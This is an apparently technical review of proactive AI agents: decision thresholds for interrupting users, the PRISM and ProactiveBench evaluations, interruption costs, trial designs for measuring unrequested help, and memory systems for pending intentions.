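Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out the rule for software that shares control with its user. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants a particular kind of help. The software either acts or stays silent, and the user either wants the help or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility $u$, a number for how good the outcome is for the user. The expected utilities are

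$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

$$EU(\text{silent}) = p\,u(\text{silent, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{silent, unwanted})$$

Only the differences matter. Let $B$ be how much better it is to act than to stay silent when the user wants help, and $C$ how much worse it is when the user doesn't. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $pB - (1-p)C$, so the software should act when

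$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose a message about the notice date saves the consultant ten minutes if it is welcome and wastes two if it isn't. The agent should then send it only if the probability that it is welcome is above a threshold of 2/12, or about 17%. If the consultant is concentrating so hard that an unwanted message would waste 15 minutes, the threshold rises to 15/25, or 60%. An agent that estimates the probability at 40% should speak in the first case and stay silent in the second.

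But a user being busy isn't always a reason for the agent to stay silent. Horvitz points out that missing out on help can hurt users more when they are in a hurry, which lowers the threshold for stepping in.

Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that added scheduling help to Outlook. When the user opened an email, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or book an appointment. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether to help, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in.

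### Options between silence and action

Asking a question has its own costs and benefits, so it gets its own range of probabilities. Suppose that booking a meeting saves the consultant five minutes if they want it and takes five minutes to undo if they don't. Asking first saves four minutes if they want the meeting and wastes one if they don't. Asking beats silence when $4p > 1-p$, which means above 20%. Booking beats asking when

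$$5p - 5(1-p) > 4p - (1-p)$$

which means above 80%. Between those two values the agent should ask.

An agent has other options too:

| Option | What the consultant's agent might do | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | Hold the notice date until the consultant next opens the bakery's folder | The help will be just as useful later |
| Ask | "Should I watch for signs that the bakery may leave?" | The agent doesn't know what the consultant wants |
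| Suggest | Send one line saying that notice is due by 30 January | The fact is useful, and what to do about it is the consultant's choice |
| Prepare a draft | Leave an unsent email to the finance director in the drafts folder | The work is routine and its purpose is clear |

LookOut also waited before offering help. Horvitz's team found that people took longer to become ready for scheduling help when an email was longer, so the program delayed its offer according to the message's length. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) suggests using the short pauses when someone is waiting for an agent to finish a task. The user has already stopped work, so a relevant message may be less disruptive than usual. Waiting only works while the message is still useful, so a reminder about 30 January has to arrive before the 31st.

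An agent can also do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

The best option can change as evidence arrives. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026), a position paper from Google Labs, imagines a payment company announcing that it will retire an old version of its software interface in two weeks. At first the developer is dealing with an unrelated emergency and nothing is failing, so the agent should stay silent. Later the developer starts changing the checkout code, automatic tests begin to show warnings, and the team agrees to switch that week. The agent should now tell the developer about the deadline. If the developer hands over the routine part of the switch, the agent can draft the changes.

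Bui and Evangelopoulos checked the public documentation of five coding agents, including Google's Jules, and found no clear sign that any of them estimates how much an interruption would disrupt the user or treats silence as an explicit choice.

### PRISM's two probabilities

Horvitz's rule uses one probability, that the user wants help. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates two, the probability that the user needs help, $p_{\text{need}}$, and the probability that the user would accept the offer, $p_{\text{accept}}$. A user may need help but reject the offer, perhaps because it comes at a bad moment, or may accept a pleasant suggestion without needing it. PRISM also uses two costs, $C_{FA}$ for a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ for missed help (a "false negative").

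Speaking has a cost only if the user rejects the offer, so its expected cost is

$$(1-p_{\text{accept}})\,C_{FA}$$

Silence has a cost only if the user needed help and would have accepted it:

$$p_{\text{accept}}\; p_{\text{need}}\; C_{FN}$$

The agent should speak when speaking costs no more than silence. Collecting the terms in $p_{\text{accept}}$ gives

$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + p_{\text{need}}\, C_{FN}}$$

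With equal costs, a need of 0.2 gives a threshold of $1/1.2$, or 0.83, and a need of 0.9 gives $1/1.9$, or 0.53. The agent would therefore make an offer with a 70% chance of acceptance only in the second case. If the agent is certain that the user needs help, the formula reduces to Horvitz's, with $C_{FA}$ as the cost and $C_{FN}$ as the benefit.

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that need and acceptance are independent, which seems unlikely because people are more willing to accept help when they need it. Suppose a user needs help half the time and accepts an offer exactly when they need it. The chance that staying silent withholds help the user needs and would accept is then 50%, but the formula gives 25%. In such cases, PRISM's rule will tend to keep the agent silent too often.

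Most decisions are easy, so PRISM makes them with a quick estimate. It runs a slower pass, with more reasoning, only when the estimated chance of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.53, an estimate of 0.8 leads straight to an offer, while 0.58 triggers the slower pass. This happened in about 11% of cases:

| Method | F1 | Response time, 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
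| Quick estimate only | 83.1% | 176 ms |
| Slow pass every time | 86.8% | 312 ms |
| Slow pass near the threshold | 88.2% | 196 ms |

The time saving is convincing. The small lead over always using the slow pass is less convincing because the test had only 233 clips of user activity, which makes one percentage point about two clips.

### How well PRISM did

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,800 examples produced by a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. They favoured examples where the user accepted the offer and the larger model's probabilities were accurate. They then tested the result on ProactiveBench:

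| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 48.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive, an earlier specialised model | 100% | 49.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B without PRISM's training | 73.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | 72.4% | 83.3% |
| PRISM | 98.9% | 77.1% | 86.6% |

The paper highlights PRISM's 20-point gain over the earlier specialised model. Its gain over DeepSeek-R1 is 3.3 points, which is still good for a much smaller model. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the three models that judged the answers, but human raters also put PRISM ahead, at 84.9% to 82.1%.

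These scores don't show that the adaptive threshold works. When Fu and colleagues tested thresholds on Qwen3-8B before training it, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 of 80.7%, compared with 70.3% for the one that adapted to need.

They blame poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance actually happen. Errors in the model's estimate of the user's need shift an adaptive threshold but do no harm with a fixed one, which ignores the estimate. If the true need is 0.9 but the model puts it at 0.2, the adaptive threshold rises from 0.53 to 0.83, and the agent withholds an offer that had a 70% chance of acceptance.

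After the training, the estimate of need did seem to help. When Fu and colleagues set it to 1 for every event, which made the threshold constant, precision fell from 77% to 46%. A better-chosen constant threshold might also have done well. Rescaling the trained model's probabilities to improve their calibration raised F1 by another 1.5 points.

It is also unclear which formula the experiments used. Written as odds, the condition derived above is

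$$\frac{p_{\text{accept}}}{1-p_{\text{accept}}} \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{p_{\text{need}}\, C_{FN}}$$

The paper's appendix prints the fraction on the right upside down. This error leads to the threshold $p_{\text{need}}C_{FN}/(C_{FA}+p_{\text{need}}C_{FN})$, which the appendix describes as the default in the code and the one used for all reported results. With equal costs, this threshold is 0.17 when the probability of need is 0.2 and 0.47 when it is 0.9, so the agent would speak more readily to users who were less likely to need help. That could be another reason why the adaptive threshold did worse.

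Some of the results fit the correct formula better than the inverted one. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty for a false alarm from 0.25 to 1.2 times the penalty for missed help, recall fell from 100% to 90% and precision rose from 70% to 77%. The correct formula predicts that the agent will step in less often after this change, while the inverted one predicts the opposite. Anyone who builds on PRISM should rederive the threshold and test it on their own data.

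PRISM also uses fixed penalties for missed help and false alarms, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, a false alarm does less harm when the user is visibly stuck, and missed help does more harm as a deadline approaches. For example, the bakery's notice date matters far more in the last week of January than in November.

### When the user rarely needs help

Calibration is especially difficult when users seldom need help. The desktop demo that Liu and colleagues cite makes 1,920 checks in an eight-hour day. Suppose the user needs help at 10 of them, and the agent makes the wrong call 1% of the time, whether or not the user needs help. On average, it will offer help at 9.9 of those 10 checks and at about 19 of the other 1,910, so roughly two in three offers will be unwanted.

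| Error rate | Useful offers a day | False alarms a day | Share of offers that are useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9.5 | 95.5 | 9% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 19.1 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 1.9 | 84% |

When an agent with a 1% error rate detects a need, the chance that the user really needs help is only 34%. By the basic rule, if a false alarm does as much harm as useful help does good, the threshold is 50% and the agent should stay silent. If the help does five times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the threshold is 17% and the agent should speak.

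A model trained on data where need is common will estimate this probability far too high when need is rare. If users needed help in half of all cases, a detection by the same agent would be right 99% of the time, or odds of 99 to 1. In the working day above, the odds of need before any detection are 1 to 191. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.52 to 1, which is the 34% in the table. Builders can make this correction if they know how often their users need help.

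Like ProactiveBench's training data, tests of proactive agents often contain a far larger share of moments when help is needed than a normal day does. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in group chats, used equal numbers of cases for speaking and silence. PRISM's "false-alarm rate" of 22.9% is the share of offers that were unwanted, not the share of quiet moments that the agent interrupted. To match that rate in the example above, an agent that caught all ten needs could raise only three false alarms a day, or about one in every 640 quiet checks.

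The example is simplified. A real need may last for several checks, and one misunderstanding can cause a run of false alarms. A harness can prevent repeats by limiting how often the agent speaks, though a strict limit may also block useful offers.

### What interruptions cost people

The rule needs an estimate of how much an interruption disrupts work, and some of the best evidence comes from studies of programmers. *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2009) analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers and found that the programmer started coding within a minute in only 10% of sessions. *Programmer Interrupted*, a post about nearly the same data, reports that programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code after resuming work.

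The recordings measure how long programmers took to resume work when they came back to a task, so they are better evidence of the delay caused by pulling someone away from a task altogether. Someone who glances at a one-line notification and dismisses it may never have left the task, so it would be a mistake to count every notification as 15 minutes of lost work. Not all of the delay is wasted, either, since programmers usually looked through other parts of the code before they edited anything.

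The moment matters too. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added proactive suggestions about code quality to a programming tool made by JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days on their own work, and the researchers logged 229 interventions of three kinds:

- **After a commit**, when the developer had just saved a finished piece of work, the developer opened 52% of 155 offers.
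- **After an unclear request to the AI**, the developer opened 46% of 35 offers and dismissed 23%.
- **After the developer had declined an edit by the AI**, the developer opened 31% of 39 offers and dismissed 62%. One participant compared these to advertising.

Developers who opened an offer didn't necessarily accept its advice, and only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable. The offers also differed in content depending on when they appeared. Developers may prefer a review of finished work to another attempt from an AI whose edit they have just rejected, whatever the timing. The number of active machines fell from 18 to 8 over the five days, so the later results may come from the people who liked the tool most. The study supports offering help at natural breaks in the work, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from timing alone.

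Developers also responded faster to suggestions they hadn't requested, taking 45 seconds on average compared with 101 seconds for requested ones. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. Developers may equally have saved their harder problems for the chats they started themselves.

People differ in how much bad timing they will tolerate. *Pro²Assist* (2026) gives step-by-step help with practical tasks through wearable cameras. In its study of 20 people, a participant who already knew the task saw no use in waiting for an instruction on a simple step, though a beginner might have welcomed it. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed students and found that those who expected a proactive tutor to adapt to them were more willing to accept one, while those who expected it to be annoying were less willing.

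### A comparison of coding assistants

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of how much an assistant should offer. In the study, 65 students wrote code for 20 minutes with a proactive assistant and 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant, in random order. Each student tried one of three proactive versions. When the student paused, two versions offered up to three suggestions at a time, then waited at least 20 seconds before offering more. One of these could also preview a suggestion as changes to the student's code. The third, "persistent" version offered up to five suggestions and waited only 5 seconds.

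| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 12% | 47% |

The proactive versions could see the student's code, but the ordinary chat assistant couldn't. This must account for some of the gain in tests passed, and one student gave it as the reason for preferring the proactive version. Comparing the three proactive versions with each other is fairer, since all of them could see the code. For the persistent version, though, Chen and colleagues changed the frequency of suggestions and also removed some of the instructions that guided them.

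Students opened more suggestions from the persistent version than from the version without previews (9.5 vs. 6.4 per task) but copied fewer (2.1 vs. 3.1). These differences were not statistically significant, but they fit the complaints that the persistent assistant was distracting.

### How much initiative should an agent take?

The best argument for stepping in unasked is that people often don't ask for help that would benefit them. They may not notice the problem, or may not know what the agent can do about it. One student in Chen and colleagues' study liked getting suggestions they "didn't know to ask for", such as corrections to spelling errors. In the tasks that involved building a small system, all students were told to write their own tests, and 33% did so with a proactive assistant, compared with 13% with ordinary chat.

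The same thing happens in online surveys. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fewer than 10% of respondents typically used optional explanations, and many had already misread a question by the time help arrived. In the paper's own experiment, 32 people answered difficult factual questions while a system used skin sensors and mouse movements to estimate when they were struggling. Help that followed these estimates raised accuracy from 41% to 62%. It also cut the share of needs that the system missed from 51% to 23%, compared with help at deliberately wrong or random times. This is good evidence for timing help to when people are struggling, but most office workers won't wear a skin sensor.

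Builders can easily undervalue this kind of help because users notice every false alarm but seldom learn about help they didn't get. The consultant will complain about a pointless message on Tuesday but may never find out that the agent had the notice date in November and didn't mention it.

One argument for restraint is that users may rarely need help. If they need it at only a few moments a day, even an accurate agent will interrupt them needlessly more often than it helps, and people who turn it off also lose its useful offers. Frequent help can also leave people with less understanding of their own work. One student in Chen and colleagues' study didn't want constant suggestions for this reason.

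The persistent assistant shows where the two sides disagree. Students passed more tests with it than with ordinary chat, but fewer than half preferred it. Someone who cares about output over 20 minutes could call it a success. For an agent meant to run all day for years, the preference is probably the better guide, because an assistant can't help people who switch it off. None of these studies ran long enough to test this.

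An agent can avoid much of the conflict by preparing work unprompted but interrupting sparingly. It can look up the notice date, check the contract and write a draft without distracting the consultant, then wait for a natural break to present the work unless the matter is urgent. A wrong guess then wastes mostly computing time.

Some interruptions will remain, and the right number depends on the person. LookOut let users set the utilities or choose how confident the program had to be before it asked or acted. A consultant might want a low threshold for anything that could lose a client and a very high one for everything else. A single setting for how often the agent speaks can't provide that.

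## How can anyone tell whether unrequested help was worth having?

To set those thresholds well, a builder needs to know which past interruptions helped and when staying silent was a mistake. Requested work is easier to score because the request roughly defines a good result. When the consultant asks for a briefing, a grader can check that it contains the price and the end date. Nobody asked for a reminder about the bakery's notice date, so the grader has no request to check it against, and a reminder about an unpaid invoice might have been just as useful.

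Silence is even harder to score, because it leaves no message to grade and no reaction to count.

A user's reaction to the agent's message depends partly on when it arrives. The consultant might welcome the date on a quiet morning and dismiss it during a call, so a dismissal doesn't prove that the content was useless. *FLUID* (2026), a study of task guidance, accounts for timing by giving each piece of help a window that opens when the need first appears and closes when the help stops being useful. Help outside the window scores zero, and the score for help inside it depends on when it arrives. Someone still has to decide which pieces of help to include in the scoring.

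### The labels behind ProactiveBench

Many of the scores in the last two sections come from ProactiveBench, which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, built as follows:

1. Monitoring software recorded people's typing, mouse use, web pages and programming tools. A language model turned the records into short descriptions of events. The test set has 233 of these real events.
2. For training, language models simulated users and their surroundings, producing another 6,790 events.
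3. To collect examples for a judge, nine language models proposed tasks for each event, and the researchers kept the five proposals most similar to one another. Three annotators marked each one "accept", "reject" or "reject all", which meant that the events didn't suggest any task. The majority decided.
4. The researchers trained a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on 1,640 of these labelled entries and kept 120 to test it.

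The trained judge reads the recent events and the agent's proposal, then accepts or rejects the proposal. In one example, an agent offered to open a terminal after a user switched to a code editor and did nothing there, which was a false alarm. When an agent makes no proposal, the judge can accept or reject that too.

The trained judge matched the annotators on 110 of the 120 test entries. The published percentages imply that all ten errors were in cases where the agent stayed silent. The judge approved 6 of the 30 silences that the annotators counted as missed help, and rejected 4 of the 30 that they thought were right. GPT-4o, without this training, did much worse. It approved all 30 unwanted offers and 29 of the 30 silences where the user needed help.

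The labels also have limits. At most one of the three annotators could have been the person at the keyboard, so they were mostly guessing what somebody else would want. Often there was also no single right answer. By Liu and colleagues' count, help is required at about 24% of events in the test annotations and silence is acceptable at about 51%, but every suggestion is rejected at only 14%. So at roughly 37% of events, the agent could either make an acceptable suggestion or stay silent.

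Recall on this test is also easy to misread, because the formula counts a miss only when the agent stays silent. If a user needs help ten times and the agent makes one good offer and nine useless ones, its precision is 10% but its recall is 100%. The near-perfect recall of many models on ProactiveBench therefore shows mainly that they kept making offers.

Small changes to the evaluation rules can change scores substantially. When Lu and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini make up to three suggestions at once and counted the set as right if the judge accepted any of them, its F1 score rose from 52% to 79%. The score doesn't account for the effort of reading the others.

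### One model, two very different scores

Qwen3-8B shows how much the setup matters. Two papers tested it on ProactiveBench before adding their own methods:

| | Fu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 73% | 15% |
| Recall | 74% | 99% |
| F1 | 73% | 26% |
| Judge | Majority vote of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ProactiveBench's trained judge |
| Prompt for Qwen3-8B | Not printed in the paper | The benchmark's original prompt |
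| Events where the model stayed silent (estimate) | 39% | 5% |

Human ratings give some support to both judges. Fu and colleagues compared their panel's judgments with the majority view of seven volunteers on 229 events and found 89% agreement, close to the trained judge's 92% on its own test.

The judges can't explain the whole gap, though. The last row, calculated from each paper's precision, recall and accuracy, shows what the model did before any judge saw the result. Qwen3-8B offered help at nearly every event in one paper but held back at more than a third of events in the other. The most likely reason is a difference in the prompt or in how the researchers ran the model.

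A control experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much a prompt can affect scores. They kept the trained judge but told Qwen3-8B to write one short sentence that began with a concrete deliverable, or stay silent. Its F1 rose from 26% to 55%. The remaining 18-point gap between the two papers could come from the judges or from other differences in setup. Scoring the same saved outputs with both judges would show how much the judges contribute.

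Comparisons are sound when the systems share a judge, a prompt and the same events. PRISM's lead of about three points over DeepSeek-R1 holds up fairly well, since two other panels of models found a similar gap. Its 20-point lead over the earlier specialised model does not hold up, because that model's score almost certainly came from Lu and colleagues' judge. The scores that Fu and colleagues list for it and four other models match Lu and colleagues' table to the hundredth of a point. In the graph-controller study, the cleanest comparisons changed only one part, for example by replacing the chosen files and applications with random ones.

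### Asking the people who were in the conversation

In their PITCH benchmark (*When Should AI Chime In?*, October 2026), Wang, Yu and colleagues avoid some of the guesswork by asking the people who would have received the help. They also fix the content of each message, so that only the timing varies. They recruited 89 people, who held 35 typed group chats about research questions or plans for trips and events. Each chat had two to four people and lasted 15 to 25 minutes.

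Afterwards the participants wrote factual messages that could have helped their group, such as the price of a hotel they had discussed. Each member reread the chat and marked the best turn for each message and the range of acceptable turns, or said that it should not appear. They then saw one another's answers and could revise their own. This produced 384 messages and 1,091 judgments.

Everyone in a group chose the same best turn for only 30% of messages, but for 77% there was at least one turn that everyone found acceptable. Some disagreements were reasonable, since a suggestion about snacks could fit when food first came up or much later, when the group returned to it.

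Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the live version, a model saw one turn at a time and decided whether to post the message. In two other versions, it could see five turns ahead or read the whole chat before deciding.

| Who placed the message | Matched someone's best turn | Fell in someone's acceptable range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
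| Models, whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Outside people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The gap between the first and third rows shows that a model can recognise a good moment when it sees the complete record and still fail to wait for one in the live version. Tests that show a model the complete record can therefore miss this failure. In the live version, 46% of placements came before anyone's acceptable range had opened, and only 1% came after every range had closed. Another model classified the reasons that the tested models gave for posting, and it labelled 93% as being about relevance. Almost none were about whether to wait for a better moment.

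Some posts come too early because the rules make the first "yes" final. If the acceptable range opens after 25 turns, a model with a 2.4% chance of wrongly answering "yes" at each of those turns will post too early about 46% of the time, since $1 - 0.976^{25} \approx 0.46$. The outside people worked under the same rule, and 40% of their placements were early. They did slightly better than the average model but worse than the best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, which matched someone's best turn 32.8% of the time.

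PITCH provides good evidence about when to deliver a message that is worth delivering, but little about whether to deliver one at all, because the participants wrote the messages to be helpful and only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were that a message should not appear. The participants also judged with hindsight. Nobody knows whether posting the hotel price would have improved the discussion, because it would have changed what people said next.

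### Why a dental study has an advantage

Tang and colleagues argue that scores on recorded data can't by themselves predict how much a deployed agent will help, and that builders need counterfactual evidence. For a message the agent sent, that means evidence of what would have happened if the agent hadn't sent it.

Letting people try an agent isn't enough to tell whether its unrequested help was worth having. In *Jarvis* (2026), groups used an agent that spoke up in their discussions. Their average rating for "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 when it just spoke to 4.70 when it first raised a virtual hand. But the hand-raising version always came second, so some of the rise may have come from people getting used to the agent.

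Mobile health researchers randomise prompts to find out whether they help. An's survey of intervention timing, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, argues that these researchers can learn good timing because they have a validated outcome to measure soon after each prompt. Open-ended assistance has no agreed equivalent, so builders lack a shared reward for training agents and a common outcome for testing them. They could measure how often users accept help, but an agent trained to maximise acceptance could learn to send pleasant trivia. An proposes a benchmark that explicitly penalises interruptions. This would make tests more comparable, but someone would still have to show that users benefit more from agents with better scores.

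The toothbrushing trial that Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, describe is a clear example of what health researchers can do:

1. Participants gave their usual brushing times for mornings and evenings, on weekdays and weekends.
2. At 4 a.m. and 4 p.m. each day, the system drew lots to decide whether to send a prompt in the next 12 hours.
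3. If the draw came up "yes", the system sent the prompt at the participant's usual time.
4. An electronic toothbrush recorded any brushing, whether or not there had been a prompt.

This is a micro-randomised trial because the random draw is repeated at every decision instead of being made once per person. The trial enrolled 79 people for 70 days each, with up to 140 draws per person. The probability of a prompt can vary between draws, but if researchers know it for each draw, they can adjust for it and fairly compare half-days with and without a prompt. The half-days without a prompt provide a record of what happens when no help is offered, which is normally missing.

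If $A_t$ is 1 when the system sends a prompt and 0 when it doesn't, $p_t$ is the probability of sending, and $Y_t$ is the outcome, then the average effect over $n$ decisions is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{A_tY_t}{p_t}-\frac{(1-A_t)Y_t}{1-p_t}\right)$$

Dividing by the probabilities corrects for moments when a prompt was more or less likely than usual.

Prompts also often came too late. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and brushing, people had brushed before the prompt arrived. Participants had chosen the prompt times themselves, so asking users in advance when they want help is a poor substitute for measuring when it would be useful. In a newer trial, the system adjusts the time as it learns each person's habits.

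### What an office trial would take

An office assistant could run the same kind of trial on a narrow task, such as reminding the consultant about clients' emails that have gone a day without an answer. *The CAST-framework* (2026), a research plan for studying social media use, lists four quantities to fix beforehand. For the office they might be:

| Quantity | Possible choice |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome | The client gets a reply within the next 24 hours |
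| Smallest effect worth detecting | A rise from 30% to 40% |
| Usable decision points | Four a day per person, for 20 working days |
| Probability of sending | One half |

Whenever the agent found such an email and the consultant wasn't in a meeting, the harness would log the moment and randomly choose whether to send the reminder or hold it. It would check the mailbox a day later. It should also record how long the consultant took to get back to other work, or the trial would measure the benefits of reminders but not the disruption they cause. To study timing alone, the harness could randomly choose between sending the reminder at once and waiting for the next natural break.

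By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), this trial needs about 350 moments in each condition, which nine people could supply in four weeks. Detecting a rise from 30% to 32% would take about 8,400 moments per condition, or about 210 people over the same period. Both estimates are optimistic because they treat every moment as independent, when one person's habits affect all of that person's results. A company with millions of users can easily run the larger trial, but a small firm testing its own agent probably can't.

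The draw also withholds help on purpose. A responsible trial would therefore exclude urgent messages, such as one about the bakery's notice date in the last week of January, because withholding those does the most harm. The trial would also miss every opportunity the agent failed to notice, since no draw takes place then.

Measuring replies raises more privacy concerns than measuring toothbrushing. A toothbrush records little besides brushing, but measuring replies means following clients' emails after the reminder, including those of people like the finance director, who never joined the trial. The harness could work out the result on the consultant's computer and send the researchers only a "yes" or "no". That would expose less information but make the result harder to check.

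The hardest objection to answer is that some benefits arrive late. If the agent mentions the notice date in November and the consultant keeps the client in January, measuring the outcome after 24 hours would miss the benefit. Harm can build up slowly too, as people start to ignore the reminders or stop keeping track of their own deadlines. A micro-randomised trial can't easily measure these gradual effects because each person gets both conditions. Researchers would have to give the agent to some people and not to others for months. Each person would then supply one result instead of 80, so detecting the same rise from 30% to 40% would take about 700 people instead of nine.

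## What must an agent remember between runs, and does more memory help?

The consultant's agent may find the bakery's notice date in November and need it in January, perhaps hundreds of runs later. Whether it still has the date then depends on what the harness stores and puts back into the context window. Storing more records is easier than finding the right one, telling whether it calls for action now, and keeping it accurate while the agent rewrites its own notes.

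### What an agent can draw on

| Kind of information | Example from the consultant's agent | How it gets there | Typical problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current context | The email the agent is answering | The harness assembles it for each call | It is gone when the run ends |
| Records of events | On 3 November the finance director asked about a price rise | The harness logs messages, tool calls and results | They grow without limit |
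| Facts about the user | The consultant likes briefings to fit on one page | The user states them, or the model infers them | They go out of date |
| Learned procedures | If the calendar's contract link is dead, look for a signed copy in the client folder | The model writes a lesson after a run | The agent applies them where they don't fit |
| Pending intentions | On 20 January, check whether the bakery has given notice | The model records a task and its condition | The agent acts too early, too late or twice |

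Researchers often call records of events "episodic" memory and general facts "semantic" memory, terms borrowed from psychology. The facts and procedures a model infers from event records can be wrong even when every record is right.

### Files, search and summaries

**Plain files** are the simplest form of memory. *Agents that remember*, jc-aiwiki's notes on an Anthropic workshop, describes a memory store for Anthropic's hosted agents that works like a folder they can read and write across runs. The consultant's agent might open `bakery.md` at the start of a run and add a line to it at the end of the run. The consultant can also read and correct the file. Plain files work well until there are too many for the agent to guess which one it needs.

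**Search by similarity** finds records by meaning. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *RecMem*, describe a typical version:

1. The harness stores each user message together with the agent's reply.
2. A small model turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a question arrives, the harness embeds it too and compares it with the stored lists.
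4. The harness pastes the text of the closest matches into the context window along with the question.

The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two lists $v$ and $w$:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the texts are about similar things. An email asking "are your rates going up?" can therefore retrieve a note about the bakery's worries over price, even though they share no keywords. But this kind of search has trouble distinguishing last year's price from this year's.

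**Summaries** shorten the records themselves. The model might reduce six emails to "the finance director is worried about a price rise", which is short enough for the harness to load in every run without searching.

Two projects from 2023 shaped many of these designs. *Generative Agents*, by Park and colleagues, gave characters in a simulated town a running record of their experiences and retrieved entries according to how recent, important and relevant they were. *MemGPT*, by Packer and colleagues, treated the context window like a computer's limited working memory, moving text between it and larger external storage and summarizing older conversation. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026) consider MemGPT effective on medium-length tasks but warn that errors build up over successive summaries.

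### "Send the slides after approval"

Retrieval brings back what happened, but a proactive agent also has to remember to do things. Psychologists call this prospective memory. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, built a system for it called Pro-Memory, which stores each pending intention as a record:

$$m = \langle \text{id},\, g,\, c,\, \omega,\, P \rangle$$

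Here $g$ is the objective, $c$ is the condition for acting, if any, $\omega$ indicates whether the task happens once or repeatedly, and $P$ points to the messages that support the intention.

Suppose a user asks the agent to share some slides after approval. The request passes through four phases:

1. **Formation.** The model records the objective (share the slides), the condition (after approval), the type (once) and a pointer to the user's message. It doesn't yet decide how to share them. If the user had given no condition, the model would leave that field empty instead of inventing one.
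2. **Maintenance.** The intention stays on the list while unrelated messages come and go. If the user later changes the timing, the harness adds a pointer to the new message and leaves the original record as it was.
3. **Cue-guided initiation.** A colleague writes about revisions to the slides. The model compares this message with the original request and chooses among five judgments: act, wait, look something up, already satisfied, or no longer wanted. It chooses to wait. When the approval notice arrives, it chooses to act and picks a suitable way to share the slides.
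4. **Selective enactment.** The agent may have other ideas about how to respond to the same notice. The harness takes those proposals first and adds the one from memory if there is room. A final check can block an action but can't add one. Once the slides have gone out, the harness removes the intention, so a second approval notice won't send them again.

Ordinary memory goes wrong at the message about revisions in the third phase. A similarity search would rank the request highly because both texts concern the same slides, and an agent that took this ranking as a signal to act would send an unapproved draft. In one of Bei and colleagues' test cases, the task was to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two retrieval-based systems proposed the call too early, and one proposed it again after the user had cancelled it. Pro-Memory waited, then dropped the task when the user cancelled it.

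In the last phase, the harness removes a one-time intention when it issues the action, without confirming that the action worked. If the email with the slides bounced, nothing on the list would prompt the agent to try again.

### How well Pro-Memory did

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) simulates a week in which an agent makes everyday choices and must also remember to do other tasks at the right moment. The agent sees some cues only if it checks for them, for example by asking for the time. The best agent Liu and Gabriel tested, built on GPT-5.4, reached an F1 of 65.1%, and no single memory strategy worked best across the eight models.

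The table converts Bei and colleagues' percentages into counts, out of 81 scheduled tasks in 80 steps:

| Method | Sonnet 4.5: done on time | Sonnet 4.5: false alarms | Haiku 4.5: done on time | Haiku 4.5: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added memory | 35 | 18 | 39 | 46 |
| Search by similarity | 49 | 17 | 46 | 60 |
| RWM, which adds selected reminders | 52 | 7 | 46 | 13 |
| Pro-Memory | 57 | 8 | 52 | 6 |

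The Haiku columns show that finding a memory doesn't ensure that a model uses it at the right time. Search helped the smaller model complete seven more tasks on time, but also caused 14 more false alarms. *TriggerBench* (2026) found a similar gap in long histories. At 100,000 tokens, models could still find almost everything they were asked about, but their ability to act on it unprompted had fallen sharply.

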